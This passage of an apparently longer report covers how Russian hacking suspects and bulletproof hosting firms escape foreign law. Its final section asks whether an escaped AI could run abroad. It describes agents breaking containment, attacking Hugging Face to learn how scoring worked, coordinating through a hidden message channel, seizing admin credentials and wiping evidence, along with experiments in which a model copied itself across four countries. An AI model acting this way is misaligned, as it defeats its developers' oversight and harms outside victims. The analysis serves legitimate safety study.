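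A better test would compare suspects whom the United States has publicly named with those whose charges are still secret. If fear of arrest keeps hackers in Russia, the named ones should travel much less. Prosecutors will not publish the list of sealed cases, but part of the comparison might be possible without it. Journalists have used leaked Russian flight and border records to track Russian intelligence officers, and could use the same records to check whether men such as Khoroshev stopped travelling after they appeared on wanted posters. Nobody appears to have published such a study of ransomware suspects.

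## Rival extradition requests and prisoner exchanges

Russia can try to get a citizen back after foreign police have arrested him. It can file its own extradition request and hope that the country holding him chooses it over an American request, or it can arrange a prisoner exchange, in which states release prisoners to each other outside the normal legal process. Exchanges have worked much better than rival requests. Between August 2024 and January 2026, they returned four Russians whom the United States had accused of hacking or of laundering hackers' money.

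### Three requests for Alexander Vinnik

Greek police arrested Vinnik at the request of the United States on 25 July 2017, while he was on a family holiday near Thessaloniki. American prosecutors accused him of running BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange that collected almost no information about its customers. The exchange handled more than $9 billion in transactions between 2011 and 2017, and its users included ransomware groups and other criminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BTC-e Operator Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy*. Vinnik said he had only been a technical consultant.

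Russia and France then asked for Vinnik too. Russia argued that its request should come first because he was its citizen, the South African newspaper The Citizen reported, and Vinnik agreed to go there. He had good reason to, because Russia wanted him for a fraud far smaller than the billions in the American indictment. The Moscow Times (2019) put the amount at 10,000 euros, while Fox Business' *New twist in tug-of-war for Russian cybercrime suspect* gives 750 million roubles ($11 million), about a thousand times as much. Peters & Peters' *Greece suspends extradition of suspected cybercriminal Alexander Vinnik to France* (2019), a note by a London law firm, calls rival requests an increasingly common Russian tactic for getting citizens home.

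When several countries request the same person, Greek courts decide separately whether the law permits each extradition, and the justice minister then chooses among the approved requests. The supreme court approved the American request for Vinnik in December 2017, according to Proto Thema's *Greek Supreme Court rules for extradition to US of Russian cybercriminal* (2017), and the Russian and French requests the following year. These rulings did not contradict each other, since each only permitted Greece to hand him over to that country.

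The Court of Justice of the European Union's *National mechanisms for actions against decisions taken under Article 16(3)* (2023), a research note, lists what a Greek minister must consider:

- the suspect's nationality
- where the crime took place and how serious it was
- which request came first
- whether the requesting country wants to try the suspect or to make him serve an existing sentence
- whether that country undertakes to pass him on to the others afterwards.

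The list is open-ended and unranked, so any item on it can decide a case. The suspect can challenge the minister's choice in court, but judges look mainly for clear errors and breaches of fundamental rights.

On 19 December 2019 the minister signed an order sending Vinnik first to France, then to the United States and last to Russia. Vinnik went on hunger strike and appealed. The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, upheld the order on 23 January 2020, and his lawyer said he was on a plane to France within hours, according to The Washington Times (2020). The judges pointed out that if Vinnik went to Russia first, Russian law would prevent any other country from getting him. The same argument can be made against Russia whenever it competes for one of its own citizens, because its constitution bans extraditing them.

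Other EU countries weigh similar factors. The *Guidelines for deciding on competing requests for surrender and extradition* (2019) from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also mention the interests of victims and the prosecution of accomplices. Countries differ more in whether the suspect can appeal. In 2023, 15 of the 27 members gave suspects no right to challenge the choice between an EU arrest warrant and a request from outside the EU. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government may make this choice but that courts must be able to review it, according to Wahl's *ECJ Ruled on EAW Comepting with Extradition Request* (2025). Reviews will presumably slow some of these cases.

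A rival request from Russia may do no more than delay a suspect's extradition to another country. Vinnik spent two and a half years in Greek custody, though the French request and his own appeals also took time.

In December 2020 a French court sentenced Vinnik to five years for money laundering but cleared him of defrauding nearly 200 people with ransomware, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Sentenced to Jail in France for Money Laundering* (2020). In July 2022 the United States withdrew its extradition request to France. Vinnik's French lawyer, Frédéric Belot, told CoinDesk that the Americans meant to get him by way of Greece (*US Calls Off Extradition Request for BTC-e Operator Alexander Vinnik*, 2022). The Greek courts had already approved the American request, so the United States did not have to argue the case again in France. On 4 August France returned Vinnik to Greece, which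 flew him to the United States without letting him apply for asylum, according to his Greek lawyer in SecurityWeek's *Greece Flies Russian Money Launderer to US*.

Alexander Vinnik pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiracy to commit money laundering, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A judge was due to sentence him in June 2025, but he left a Californian jail on 10 February and was in Moscow three days later, according to KSAT's *Russian crypto expert Alexander Vinnik returns to Moscow in Russia-US prisoner swap* (2025). In return, Russia freed Marc Fogel, an American schoolteacher it had held since 2021 for bringing medical cannabis into the country. The White House said Vinnik had forfeited more than $100 million as part of the deal, according to CBS News' *U.S. to send cybercriminal Alexander Vinnik to Russia in prisoner swap*. His lawyers had claimed in a 2023 court filing that the Americans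 once offered to trade him for the basketball player Brittney Griner, whom Russia released in December 2022 in exchange for the arms dealer Viktor Bout.

### Roman Seleznev and the missing treaty

Seleznev hacked the payment systems of more than 500 American businesses and sold the credit card numbers he found there. According to documents quoted by Krebs on Security (2017), he tried to avoid arrest by buying plane tickets at the last minute, searching American court records for charges against him, and staying away from countries that had extradition treaties with the United States. The Maldives had no such treaty, and when American agents confronted him there in July 2014, his first question was whether it had one.

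The Maldives expelled him anyway, and the agents took him to Guam, an American territory. Russia's foreign ministry called the arrest a kidnapping, according to The Moscow Times (2014). The ministry said the United States had ignored the 1999 treaty on legal assistance, as it had when it took Bout and another Russian, Konstantin Yaroshenko, from third countries (Interfax's *Moscow* (2014)). This complaint was weak because the treaty does not restrict arrests in other countries. Seleznev's lawyers made a better one, saying that the Maldivian police had no warrant and that no Maldivian judge saw him before he left, according to the Maldives Independent's *Russian’s arrest in Maldives lawful, rules US court* (2015).

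Neither complaint helped him in the American courts. These courts have long held that they can usually try a defendant however he was brought before them, and a judge in Guam agreed with prosecutors that this covers even forcible abduction, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge says Russian's arrest in Maldives was legal*. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Roman Seleznev* (2019), the ruling on his appeal, considered two exceptions. One applies when the government breaks an extradition treaty. Seleznev had counted on the lack of a treaty to protect him, but it also meant he could not use this exception, one of the few arguments that might have freed him. The other applies when the government's conduct is "shocking and outrageous". The judges ruled that out because the Maldivian authorities had approved the arrest and cooperated.

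Still, the Maldives might have refused to hand Seleznev over if it had known that his father was a member of the Russian parliament. The Maldivian home minister, Umar Naseer, said afterwards that the government had not known this and would otherwise have talked to Russia first, according to Minivan News' *Seleznyov’s Guam hearing delayed as defence claims Maldives’ arrest was illegal*. Where there is no treaty, the outcome depends largely on which country approaches the government first.

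The Russian foreign ministry also used the arrest to repeat a travel warning it had first published in 2013. It told Russians to think seriously about the risks of going abroad if they were worried that American law enforcement might have claims against them, according to TASS's *Foreign Ministry outraged by Russian citizen's detention by US secret service*. The earlier warning hadn't helped Seleznev. He had been checking the court records himself, but his indictment was sealed, so he didn't know that he should stay at home.

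On 21 April 2017 a judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison, then the longest American sentence for cybercrime, and ordered him to pay $169 million in restitution, according to DW's *Russian hacker gets 27 years in US prison* (2017).

### Vladislav Klyushin and the exchange of August 2024

Klyushin owned M-13, a Moscow technology company that worked for the Russian government. He and his partners used stolen passwords to get into the networks of two firms that help American companies file their financial reports. They read the earnings figures before publication and traded on them, making about $93 million. One co-defendant was a former military intelligence officer whom the United States had already charged with hacking during the 2016 presidential election.

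Swiss police arrested Klyushin on 21 March 2021, when he arrived by private jet for a skiing holiday. Russia reportedly filed a rival extradition request for him too, but Switzerland extradited him to the United States that December. A jury in Boston convicted him in February 2023, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that September.

He and Seleznev went home on 1 August 2024, in an exchange of 24 prisoners from seven countries at Ankara airport. Russia and Belarus released 16 people, including the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and the Russian opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza. Western countries released eight. Of these, Putin most wanted Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for a murder in a Berlin park. The two hackers look like additions to a deal built around Krasikov. Yaroshenko and Bout had gone home in separate exchanges in 2022, while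 Seleznev stayed in prison.

### Daniil Kasatkin in Paris

French police detained Kasatkin, a 26-year-old professional basketball player from Moscow, at Charles de Gaulle airport on 21 June 2025. He had just arrived with his fiancée, according to The Record's *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*. American prosecutors alleged that he had negotiated ransoms for a network that attacked about 900 organisations, including two federal agencies. Kasatkin denied it. His lawyer, Belot, who had also represented Vinnik, said Kasatkin was useless with computers and had bought a second-hand one, which a hacker must have used.

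A French court approved Kasatkin's extradition in October, according to Nasha Niva's *Russian basketball player detained in France exchanged for Frenchman convicted in Russia* (2026). But in France, as in Greece, the government makes the final decision, and it exchanged him instead for Laurent Vinatier, a French political scientist convicted in Russia. Kasatkin flew to Moscow on 8 January 2026, and the same plane took Vinatier home.

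Vinatier worked for a Swiss organisation that mediates conflicts. A Russian court sentenced him to three years in October 2024 for gathering military information without registering as a "foreign agent", and Putin pardoned him for the exchange, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia releases French political scientist in exchange for basketball player* (2026). The FSB confirmed the exchange the same day in a statement carried by Caucasian Knot (2026).

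There seems to be no report of a later 2026 exchange that included a hacking suspect. The United States holds some candidates for a swap, including Volkov (the broker arrested in Rome) and Obrezko (who once worked for the FSB).

### Time served

| Man | Arrested | Exchanged | Time in custody | Sentence | Share served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinnik | 25 July 2017 | February 2025 | 7 years 6 months | 5 years in France; no US sentence made public | French sentence: probably all of it |
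| Seleznev | 5 July 2014 | 1 August 2024 | 10 years 1 month | 27 years | 37% |
| Klyushin | 21 March 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 4 months | 9 years | 37% |
| Kasatkin | 21 June 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 6½ months | None, as he was never tried | Not applicable |

Seleznev's arrest date is uncertain by a day, because some reports give 4 July. The percentages also slightly overstate the reduction in time served, because federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off for each year of their sentence. With good behaviour, Seleznev would have served about 23 years of his 27-year sentence. He served about 44 percent of those 23 years.

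Vinnik is the hardest to score. He spent about two and a half years in custody in each of Greece, France and the United States. France released him five years and ten days after his arrest, so he had served his whole French sentence if France counted his time in Greece, as it probably did. His lawyers told CBS News that a federal court had held a hearing shortly before he left the United States, but they would not describe it, so the judge may have sentenced him to time served.

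### What exchanges cost

The argument against exchanges is that they undo the deterrent effect of an arrest and reward Russia for taking hostages. A hacker who expects his government to get him out has less to fear from a 27-year sentence. If Russia can trade a teacher or researcher for a man American investigators spent years trying to catch, it has a reason to arrest more teachers and researchers.

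The defence of these exchanges is that the suspects still lose years of their lives and that Russia has to give something up. The first point is convincing for three of the four men. Seleznev was 30 when he was arrested and 40 when he got home. Even Klyushin's three years and four months is close to what the last four REvil defendants spent in Russian custody. Exchanges also don't return seized money, and Vinnik lost $100 million.

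How much exchanges weaken deterrence depends on whether hackers can count on one, and most can't. Nikulin, the LinkedIn hacker, seems to have served nearly all of his sentence. Most of the men who went home early had connections or knowledge that gave Moscow a reason to want them back. Seleznev's father was in parliament, Klyushin had government contracts, and Vinnik knew whose money had passed through BTC-e. An ordinary affiliate has none of these advantages, and even Seleznev waited ten years. Criminologists also generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and exchanges affect only the length. So I expect exchanges to weaken deterrence, but only modestly.

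The second half of the defence, that Russia has to make a concession, is weaker. Russia loses little by releasing a prisoner like Fogel if it can arrest someone else at an airport in an afternoon. The Americans, by contrast, took more than three years to catch Seleznev after indicting him.

That does not prove that Russia arrests people in order to trade them. It detained Vinatier in June 2024, according to the Russian human rights group Memorial, a year before Kasatkin's arrest, and it detained Fogel four years after Vinnik's arrest. But Russia can see the value of holding foreigners without having a particular trade in mind. The later espionage case against Vinatier is more suspicious. News of it emerged in August 2025, two months after Kasatkin's arrest. By then Vinatier had served more than a year of a three-year sentence, so his value in a trade was falling, and a charge that carries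 up to 20 years would have raised it again. The timing could be a coincidence, since Russian investigators often add charges against prisoners for other reasons.

Kasatkin's exchange is the hardest of the four to defend. He spent only six and a half months in custody, and no court ever tested the evidence against him, so he either escaped serious punishment or never got the chance to clear his name. The victims were largely American, but France traded him for a French citizen, and it is unclear whether Washington agreed. The Americans could hardly object on principle, because in 2024 Germany had released a convicted murderer in a deal that freed several Americans. Still, American prosecutors now have to consider that a friendly country might arrest a suspect for them, approve his extradition and then trade him for somebody else.

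## HavenCo and Russian hosting firms as refuges for servers

Russia's refusal to extradite hackers does not by itself protect the computers they use. Many of those computers are servers rented from hosting firms, and a few of these firms have sold protection from the law along with the machines. HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on a platform in the North Sea, tried to put its servers in a country of their own. Two Russian firms, Zservers and Media Land, rented servers to ransomware groups and other criminals and promised to ignore complaints, a service police call bulletproof hosting.

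### A data centre on a gun platform

During the Second World War, Britain built the platform seven miles off the English coast to hold anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2012) used company papers, the founders' own accounts and British government files to reconstruct what happened next.

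Sealand's claim to be a state was always weak, and no country officially recognises it. In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters, which were then three miles wide. The judge decided only that the Firearms Act did not apply that far out, and said Parliament could legislate for British subjects anywhere. Bates's supporters nevertheless treat the decision as a ruling that Sealand is independent. In 1987 Britain extended its waters to 12 miles, which put Sealand inside them.

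HavenCo's founders, the programmers Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to build a data haven, a place with good computers and permissive laws where customers could keep material that was illegal or at risk of seizure at home. They had met on the Caribbean island of Anguilla but ruled it out as a site because it banned pornography and gambling and its courts could close a company. On Sealand, they planned to forbid little besides spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. They expected their typical customer to be a company trying to keep its records away from the courts, and they predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

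The plans for defending the platform got most of the press attention. HavenCo promised armed guards with heavy machine guns, and server rooms full of nitrogen that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. If attackers got in anyway, the staff would switch off the servers and perhaps destroy them. Grimmelmann points out that shutting down the servers would have satisfied a government that only wanted the material offline.

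The founders also told investors that if Britain asserted its authority, HavenCo would accept British law and continue as an ordinary British data centre.

### Why HavenCo failed

HavenCo's network connection was a problem from the start. The company had planned links to several countries, with a satellite as backup. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the company providing service over it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time, and when attackers flooded it with traffic, the servers were sometimes unreachable for days. Britain never had to cut Sealand off, but could easily have done so because the platform depended on foreign companies for every connection.

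HavenCo attracted only about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, partly because it charged roughly ten times as much as similar hosts on land. Moving data to Sealand also did little to protect customers who stayed in their own countries. A court can order a company with offices in its country to produce records from anywhere in the world, and can jail the people responsible if they refuse. Gambling sites had to set up a company in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks".

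Other potential customers had cheaper options. HavenCo's only publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, later used a hosting company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law gave it all the protection it needed. Professional criminals could rent a server from a large company with a stolen credit card.

Unlike a corporate customer, a rogue AI would have no offices or directors for a court to threaten. It would still need a hosting company willing to take its money and a reliable network connection.

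HavenCo's business plan described a breach of contract as the "only risk" from Sealand, and an unlikely one, since HavenCo's staff would be occupying the platform. But HavenCo had agreed to pay Sealand large sums on a schedule that assumed large profits, which never came. In May 2002 an entrepreneur proposed to stream films from legally purchased DVDs, letting one customer at a time watch each film. The Bates family refused because they feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand. Lackey later complained that HavenCo had worked under more restrictions than an American internet provider.

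That November Sealand took over the company, promising to restructure its debts. Lackey says Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept personal computers he had left on the platform and never paid him the $220,000 he was owed. Michael Bates, Roy's son, who was running Sealand by then, disputes this and says he too put a lot of time into HavenCo for almost no return. Much of the story of the collapse comes from a talk Lackey gave in 2003, when he had good reason to be bitter. In both men's accounts, the family that controlled the platform ended up with the servers.

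Lackey could hardly sue, because he would have had to persuade a foreign court that it had authority over Sealand, and HavenCo's business depended on foreign courts having none. The new management banned copyright infringement and pornography that would be illegal in the EU. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

Scholars disagree about what HavenCo's failure means. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu saw it as proof that governments can control the internet through intermediaries such as banks. Grimmelmann thinks HavenCo suffered from too little law, because nothing on Sealand could hold the ruling family to a contract. Goldsmith and Wu's explanation fits the shortage of customers, and Grimmelmann's fits the takeover. No government, including Britain's, ever moved against the servers, so HavenCo's experience doesn't show how long Sealand could have resisted. Lackey doubted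 it could resist for long, and told an audience in 2002 that the United States would wipe Sealand out in minutes if Osama bin Laden were there.

### Zservers in Amsterdam

Zservers, also called XHost, was based in Russia and had operated since 2011, according to ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement*. It advertised on criminal forums, and its servers held the data that A. G. Ermakov allegedly stole from Medibank.

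On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers. The next day Dutch police raided a data centre in Amsterdam and seized 127 of its servers. One held hacking tools belonging to Conti and LockBit, according to the police statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. MalwareTips' *Dutch Police seizes 127 XHost servers, dismantles bulletproof hoster* notes that the building was a colocation centre, where firms rent space for their machines.

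The police did not need Russia's cooperation for any of this, because the machines were in a Dutch building and subject to Dutch law. The owners' nationality would have mattered if the Netherlands had wanted to put them on trial. The two Russians whom the United States accused of running Zservers are apparently still free.

Even so, Amsterdam had been a fairly good refuge for a while. The police investigated for more than a year before they acted, and CyberInsider's *Police dismantle bulletproof hosting provider ZServers/XHost* says it was the first time the Dutch authorities had physically shut down a bulletproof host. Security Affairs blames weak Dutch laws. Police and prosecutors had raised the problem with three ministries in 2022, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate. The document distinguishes hosts that knowingly serve criminals from those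 that take few precautions. An investigator who finds stolen data on a rented server first has to work out which kind of host it is, and a bulletproof host can pass itself off as a careless one for some time.

The Dutch have since acted against larger hosts. In November 2025 they seized more than 250 physical servers from another firm, taking thousands of virtual servers offline, according to a government letter published in Officiële Bekendmakingen. Nobody seems to have reported that Zservers has reopened under its old name, but that is weak evidence that it is gone, because a host can return under a new name with new machines.

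### Media Land in St Petersburg

Media Land is more conventional than its customers might suggest. It dates from 2015 and has a corporate office in St Petersburg, KEYT reported. Its general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, advertised on criminal forums as "Yalishanda". Britain called Media Land one of the most significant hosts of its kind, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025).

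The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group on 19 November 2025, and Australia followed a day later. The American list also included a subsidiary called Data Center Kirishi. Kirishi is a town south-east of St Petersburg, so the group probably has its own data centre there. If so, foreign police have no landlord to persuade to give them access to the servers, and the local police answer to a government that has shown no interest in shutting the group down.

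The American investigation began in 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*. A grand jury in Ohio indicted Volosovik, two associates, Media Land and a sister company, ML.Cloud, in December 2024, but the court kept the indictment sealed until 14 July 2026. Prosecutors say that criminals using the two firms targeted 42 victims in 21 states and caused losses of more than $62 million. The sanctions had named all three suspects in November 2025, so they already had good reason not to travel during the last eight months that the indictment was sealed.

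According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, Media Land also operated from China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. American and European police could have seized its machines in the last three countries. The announcement acknowledges help from the Dutch police but mentions no seizures. Investigators may have preferred to watch the traffic, or Media Land may have already moved its customers elsewhere.

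Russian hosts have good reasons to risk keeping servers abroad. Many companies block or closely watch traffic from Russia, and a connection from a Dutch address attracts less attention. Amsterdam also has some of the best internet connections in Europe. A server there is probably more useful for attacking a target in Ohio than one in Kirishi, although the one in Kirishi is much safer from the police.

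There is no public sign that Media Land has closed.

### What each refuge depended on

| | HavenCo | Zservers | Media Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the machines stood** | Sealand | Amsterdam, and possibly elsewhere | Russia, with some in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States |
| **Who supplied the network** | A provider in England, then a satellite company | Not public | Not public |
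| **Who took the payments** | HavenCo, though its customers needed banks on land | Zservers, in cryptocurrency | An employee, Kirill Zatolokin, according to the US Treasury |
| **What the host state wanted** | Sealand: money, recognition and no trouble with Britain | Netherlands: a hosting industry free of criminals | Russia: unclear, but it has taken no known action |
| **What ended or limited the service** | Sealand's takeover in 2002 | The police raid in February 2025 | Sanctions since November 2025 |

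The same three governments sanctioned Zservers and Media Land, which were both Russian and had some of the same kinds of customers. The clearest difference is that the Dutch police could enter the building where Zservers kept its machines. For servers, location seems to matter far more than the owner's nationality. For people such as Polyanin, it is harder to separate the effects of location and nationality.

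A refuge for servers needs more than a location where foreign police cannot easily seize them. Sealand and Russia both offer that, but HavenCo failed on Sealand because it had a poor network link and few customers, and because Sealand's rulers had a reason to interfere. Russia has plenty of network capacity and a banking system, and Media Land's customers attack people whom the Russian government has little wish to protect.

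### What sanctions can reach

A government that can't seize a host's machines can still forbid its own citizens and companies to do business with the host. American sanctions freeze any property that Media Land has in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. Australia makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to provide assets to Zservers or to deal with its assets. The Australian Federal Police say this includes ransom payments and cryptocurrency wallets.

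Sanctions like these rely on a jurisdictional hook, a legal ground on which a state claims authority over something abroad. If an American company sells network equipment to a sanctioned Russian host, an American court can punish the company. The effect on the host depends on whether it can replace its American, British and Australian suppliers, which becomes harder as more countries impose sanctions. Canada sanctioned Data Center Kirishi in February 2026, according to BlackSeaNews' *DATA CENTER KIRISHI LLC (DC KIRISHI LLC)*. The EU sanctioned Media Land, ML.Cloud and Volosovik on 13 July, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported that this was the first time the EU and Britain had adopted cyber sanctions simultaneously. China, where Media Land also had servers, has not joined the sanctions.

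Hosts can also dodge sanctions by transferring their networks to another business. In 2025, news that the EU was about to sanction the firm PQHosting leaked nearly two weeks early, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In that time its network passed to a new business under the Dutch company WorkTitans, which reached the rest of the internet through a single provider. The transfer got around the sanctions, but in May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested the two men who controlled WorkTitans, searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers.

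Aeza, another Russian host under American sanctions, used a British company called Hypercore as a front until the United States and Britain sanctioned that too, SecurityWeek reported. Qurium, a foundation that investigates online attacks, titled its findings on Aeza *AEZA infrastructure thrives despite sanctions*. Nobody has published figures on how many customers or suppliers Media Land has lost, so the effect of the sanctions on it is unknown. They have probably raised its costs, but sanctions do not themselves take servers offline.

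Foreign governments have other ways to disrupt a host. In October 2026 a host called Virtualine lost most of its servers, and the FBI seized its main domain, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology site. A domain name depends on a registry, and if an American court has jurisdiction over the registry, the FBI can seize the name wherever the servers are. The host then has to tell its customers where to find it, which is inconvenient but seldom puts it out of business.

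Government hackers can go further and delete data from a host's machines without permission from the country where the machines are. Australia's signals intelligence agency deleted the Medibank data from Zservers' machines, as Boileau and Gray discussed on their security podcast in *ASD torched Zservers data while admins were drunk*. This kind of operation requires a weakness in the host's defences, however, and a host that keeps backups elsewhere can restore what it lost.

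The host's own government can act more directly than any of these, if it wants to. According to The Record, Russia arrested two of Aeza's leaders, Penzev and Bozoyan, for allegedly helping to organise BlackSprut, an online drug market. The US Treasury says a part-owner, Igor Knyazev, kept Aeza's sites running while the other two dealt with the charges.

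## Whether an escaped AI could run on computers abroad

No AI system is known to have set itself up on computers beyond its developer's reach. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, broke into other organisations' systems several times. Headlines often called these incidents escapes, but in the best-documented one the model almost certainly stayed on its developer's machines throughout, so stopping it did not require a foreign government's help.

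### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes several things that headlines tend to lump together. Breaking in means getting into somebody else's computer without permission, as human hackers do. Breaking out means getting out of a sandbox, the closed-off environment in which a developer tests a model. AI agents have done both. In October 2026, Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

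Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, calls full escape an "external rogue deployment" in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. In such a deployment, a copy of the model runs on hardware that the developer does not control.

A model can break out of its confinement and into other systems by sending commands over the internet, while its weights stay where they are. In that case, its developer can stop it by shutting down the machines it runs on. A border protects a model only if a copy of its weights is in another country.

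In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into systems or out of containment, and most of the incidents began in security tests. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) attributes OpenAI's main incident to agents exploiting flaws in their containment, and Anthropic's to a misconfigured test. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. According to Fortune (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* mentions attempts to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project. According to *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026), OpenAI reported in September that its agents had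 got into Australian and American government databases after failing to complete their assigned tasks.

### Where the Hugging Face agents ran

Over several days in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

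From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents assigned one of these often looked for ways to cheat. The agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this unofficial message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

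Details in METR's account suggest that the models ran on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI had launched the agents in its own containers and given each a budget. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as automated because they came from an OpenAI server. To reach the internet more easily, the agents took over a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI describes that sandbox as a place to run scripts, send web requests and return the results. An ordinary server can do that work but could not run a large AI model.

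The end of the attack is consistent with this. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest and contacted Modal to get them removed from the sandbox. One agent noticed that a service had stopped responding, assumed the cause was heavy traffic, and decided to wait. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model, which would have achieved little if a copy had been running in another country.

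Some agents had set up small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. A program like that can stay on a foreign server for months, as ordinary malware does, but it can't plan anything.

Inside OpenAI's own systems, the agents came closer to getting what they would need for a full escape. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test run, another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Administrator access could be a step towards copying a model's weights. Six weeks after the Axios report, Sourbut still counted no full escape.

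Some commentators object to calling these agents rogue, including Oli Buckley, a security expert interviewed in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. Higgins argues that the word excuses OpenAI, since nobody seems to have barred the agents in the database cases from hacking outside servers. That is harder to argue about Hugging Face, where the agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw and METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Still, these agents were rogue for a few days at most, and they were trying to pass a test, which a copy of the model in Finland would not have helped them do.

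### The argument about rogue replication

In 2024, METR described a threat much closer to a full escape, "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with introducing this as a separate class of threat. An AI system self-replicates when it copies its own weights and software to another machine and starts the copy there.

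An escaped AI that earns or steals enough to run a second copy could in principle keep multiplying, with different hosts in different countries. Switching off one copy would leave the others running, so defenders would have to disable every one, as Air and colleagues point out.

To run on computers abroad, an escaped AI would have to copy its weights out, obtain machines with the right chips, start running on them and then keep them. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested abilities like these one at a time. The benchmark's paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them all in a row.

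Judging by their safety policies, AI companies seem to have become less worried about replication. Anthropic's policy once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have concluded that replication does little harm unless a model has other dangerous abilities. A less charitable explanation is that their models were nearing a threshold that would have been expensive to cross.

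### From Canada to India in under three hours

Air and colleagues ran their own test for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, and published it in May 2026. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the copy in India was working and could have continued.

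The borders made no difference, because a file sent from Canada to Finland doesn't have to pass a border post like the one where Polish officers stopped Vasinskyi, the Kaseya attacker.

In laboratory runs against a single machine, the same model produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of such attempts, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had to copy a Qwen model's weights because they could not access their own.

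Longer chains were much less reliable. A larger Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Those rates multiply to about one chance in a thousand of completing all three steps with one attempt at each. At 9 percent, a copy would need about 11 attempts on average to produce one more copy. Copies might still multiply at that rate if failed attempts had no consequences, but on a real network each failure could alert somebody.

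The test was also easier than a real escape would be. The researchers told the model to replicate and planted a simple weakness on each target, and nobody was defending the machines. They had rented all the machines and made sure that each had a suitable AI chip, which most servers on the internet lack. Because they controlled the machines, they could switch off every copy.

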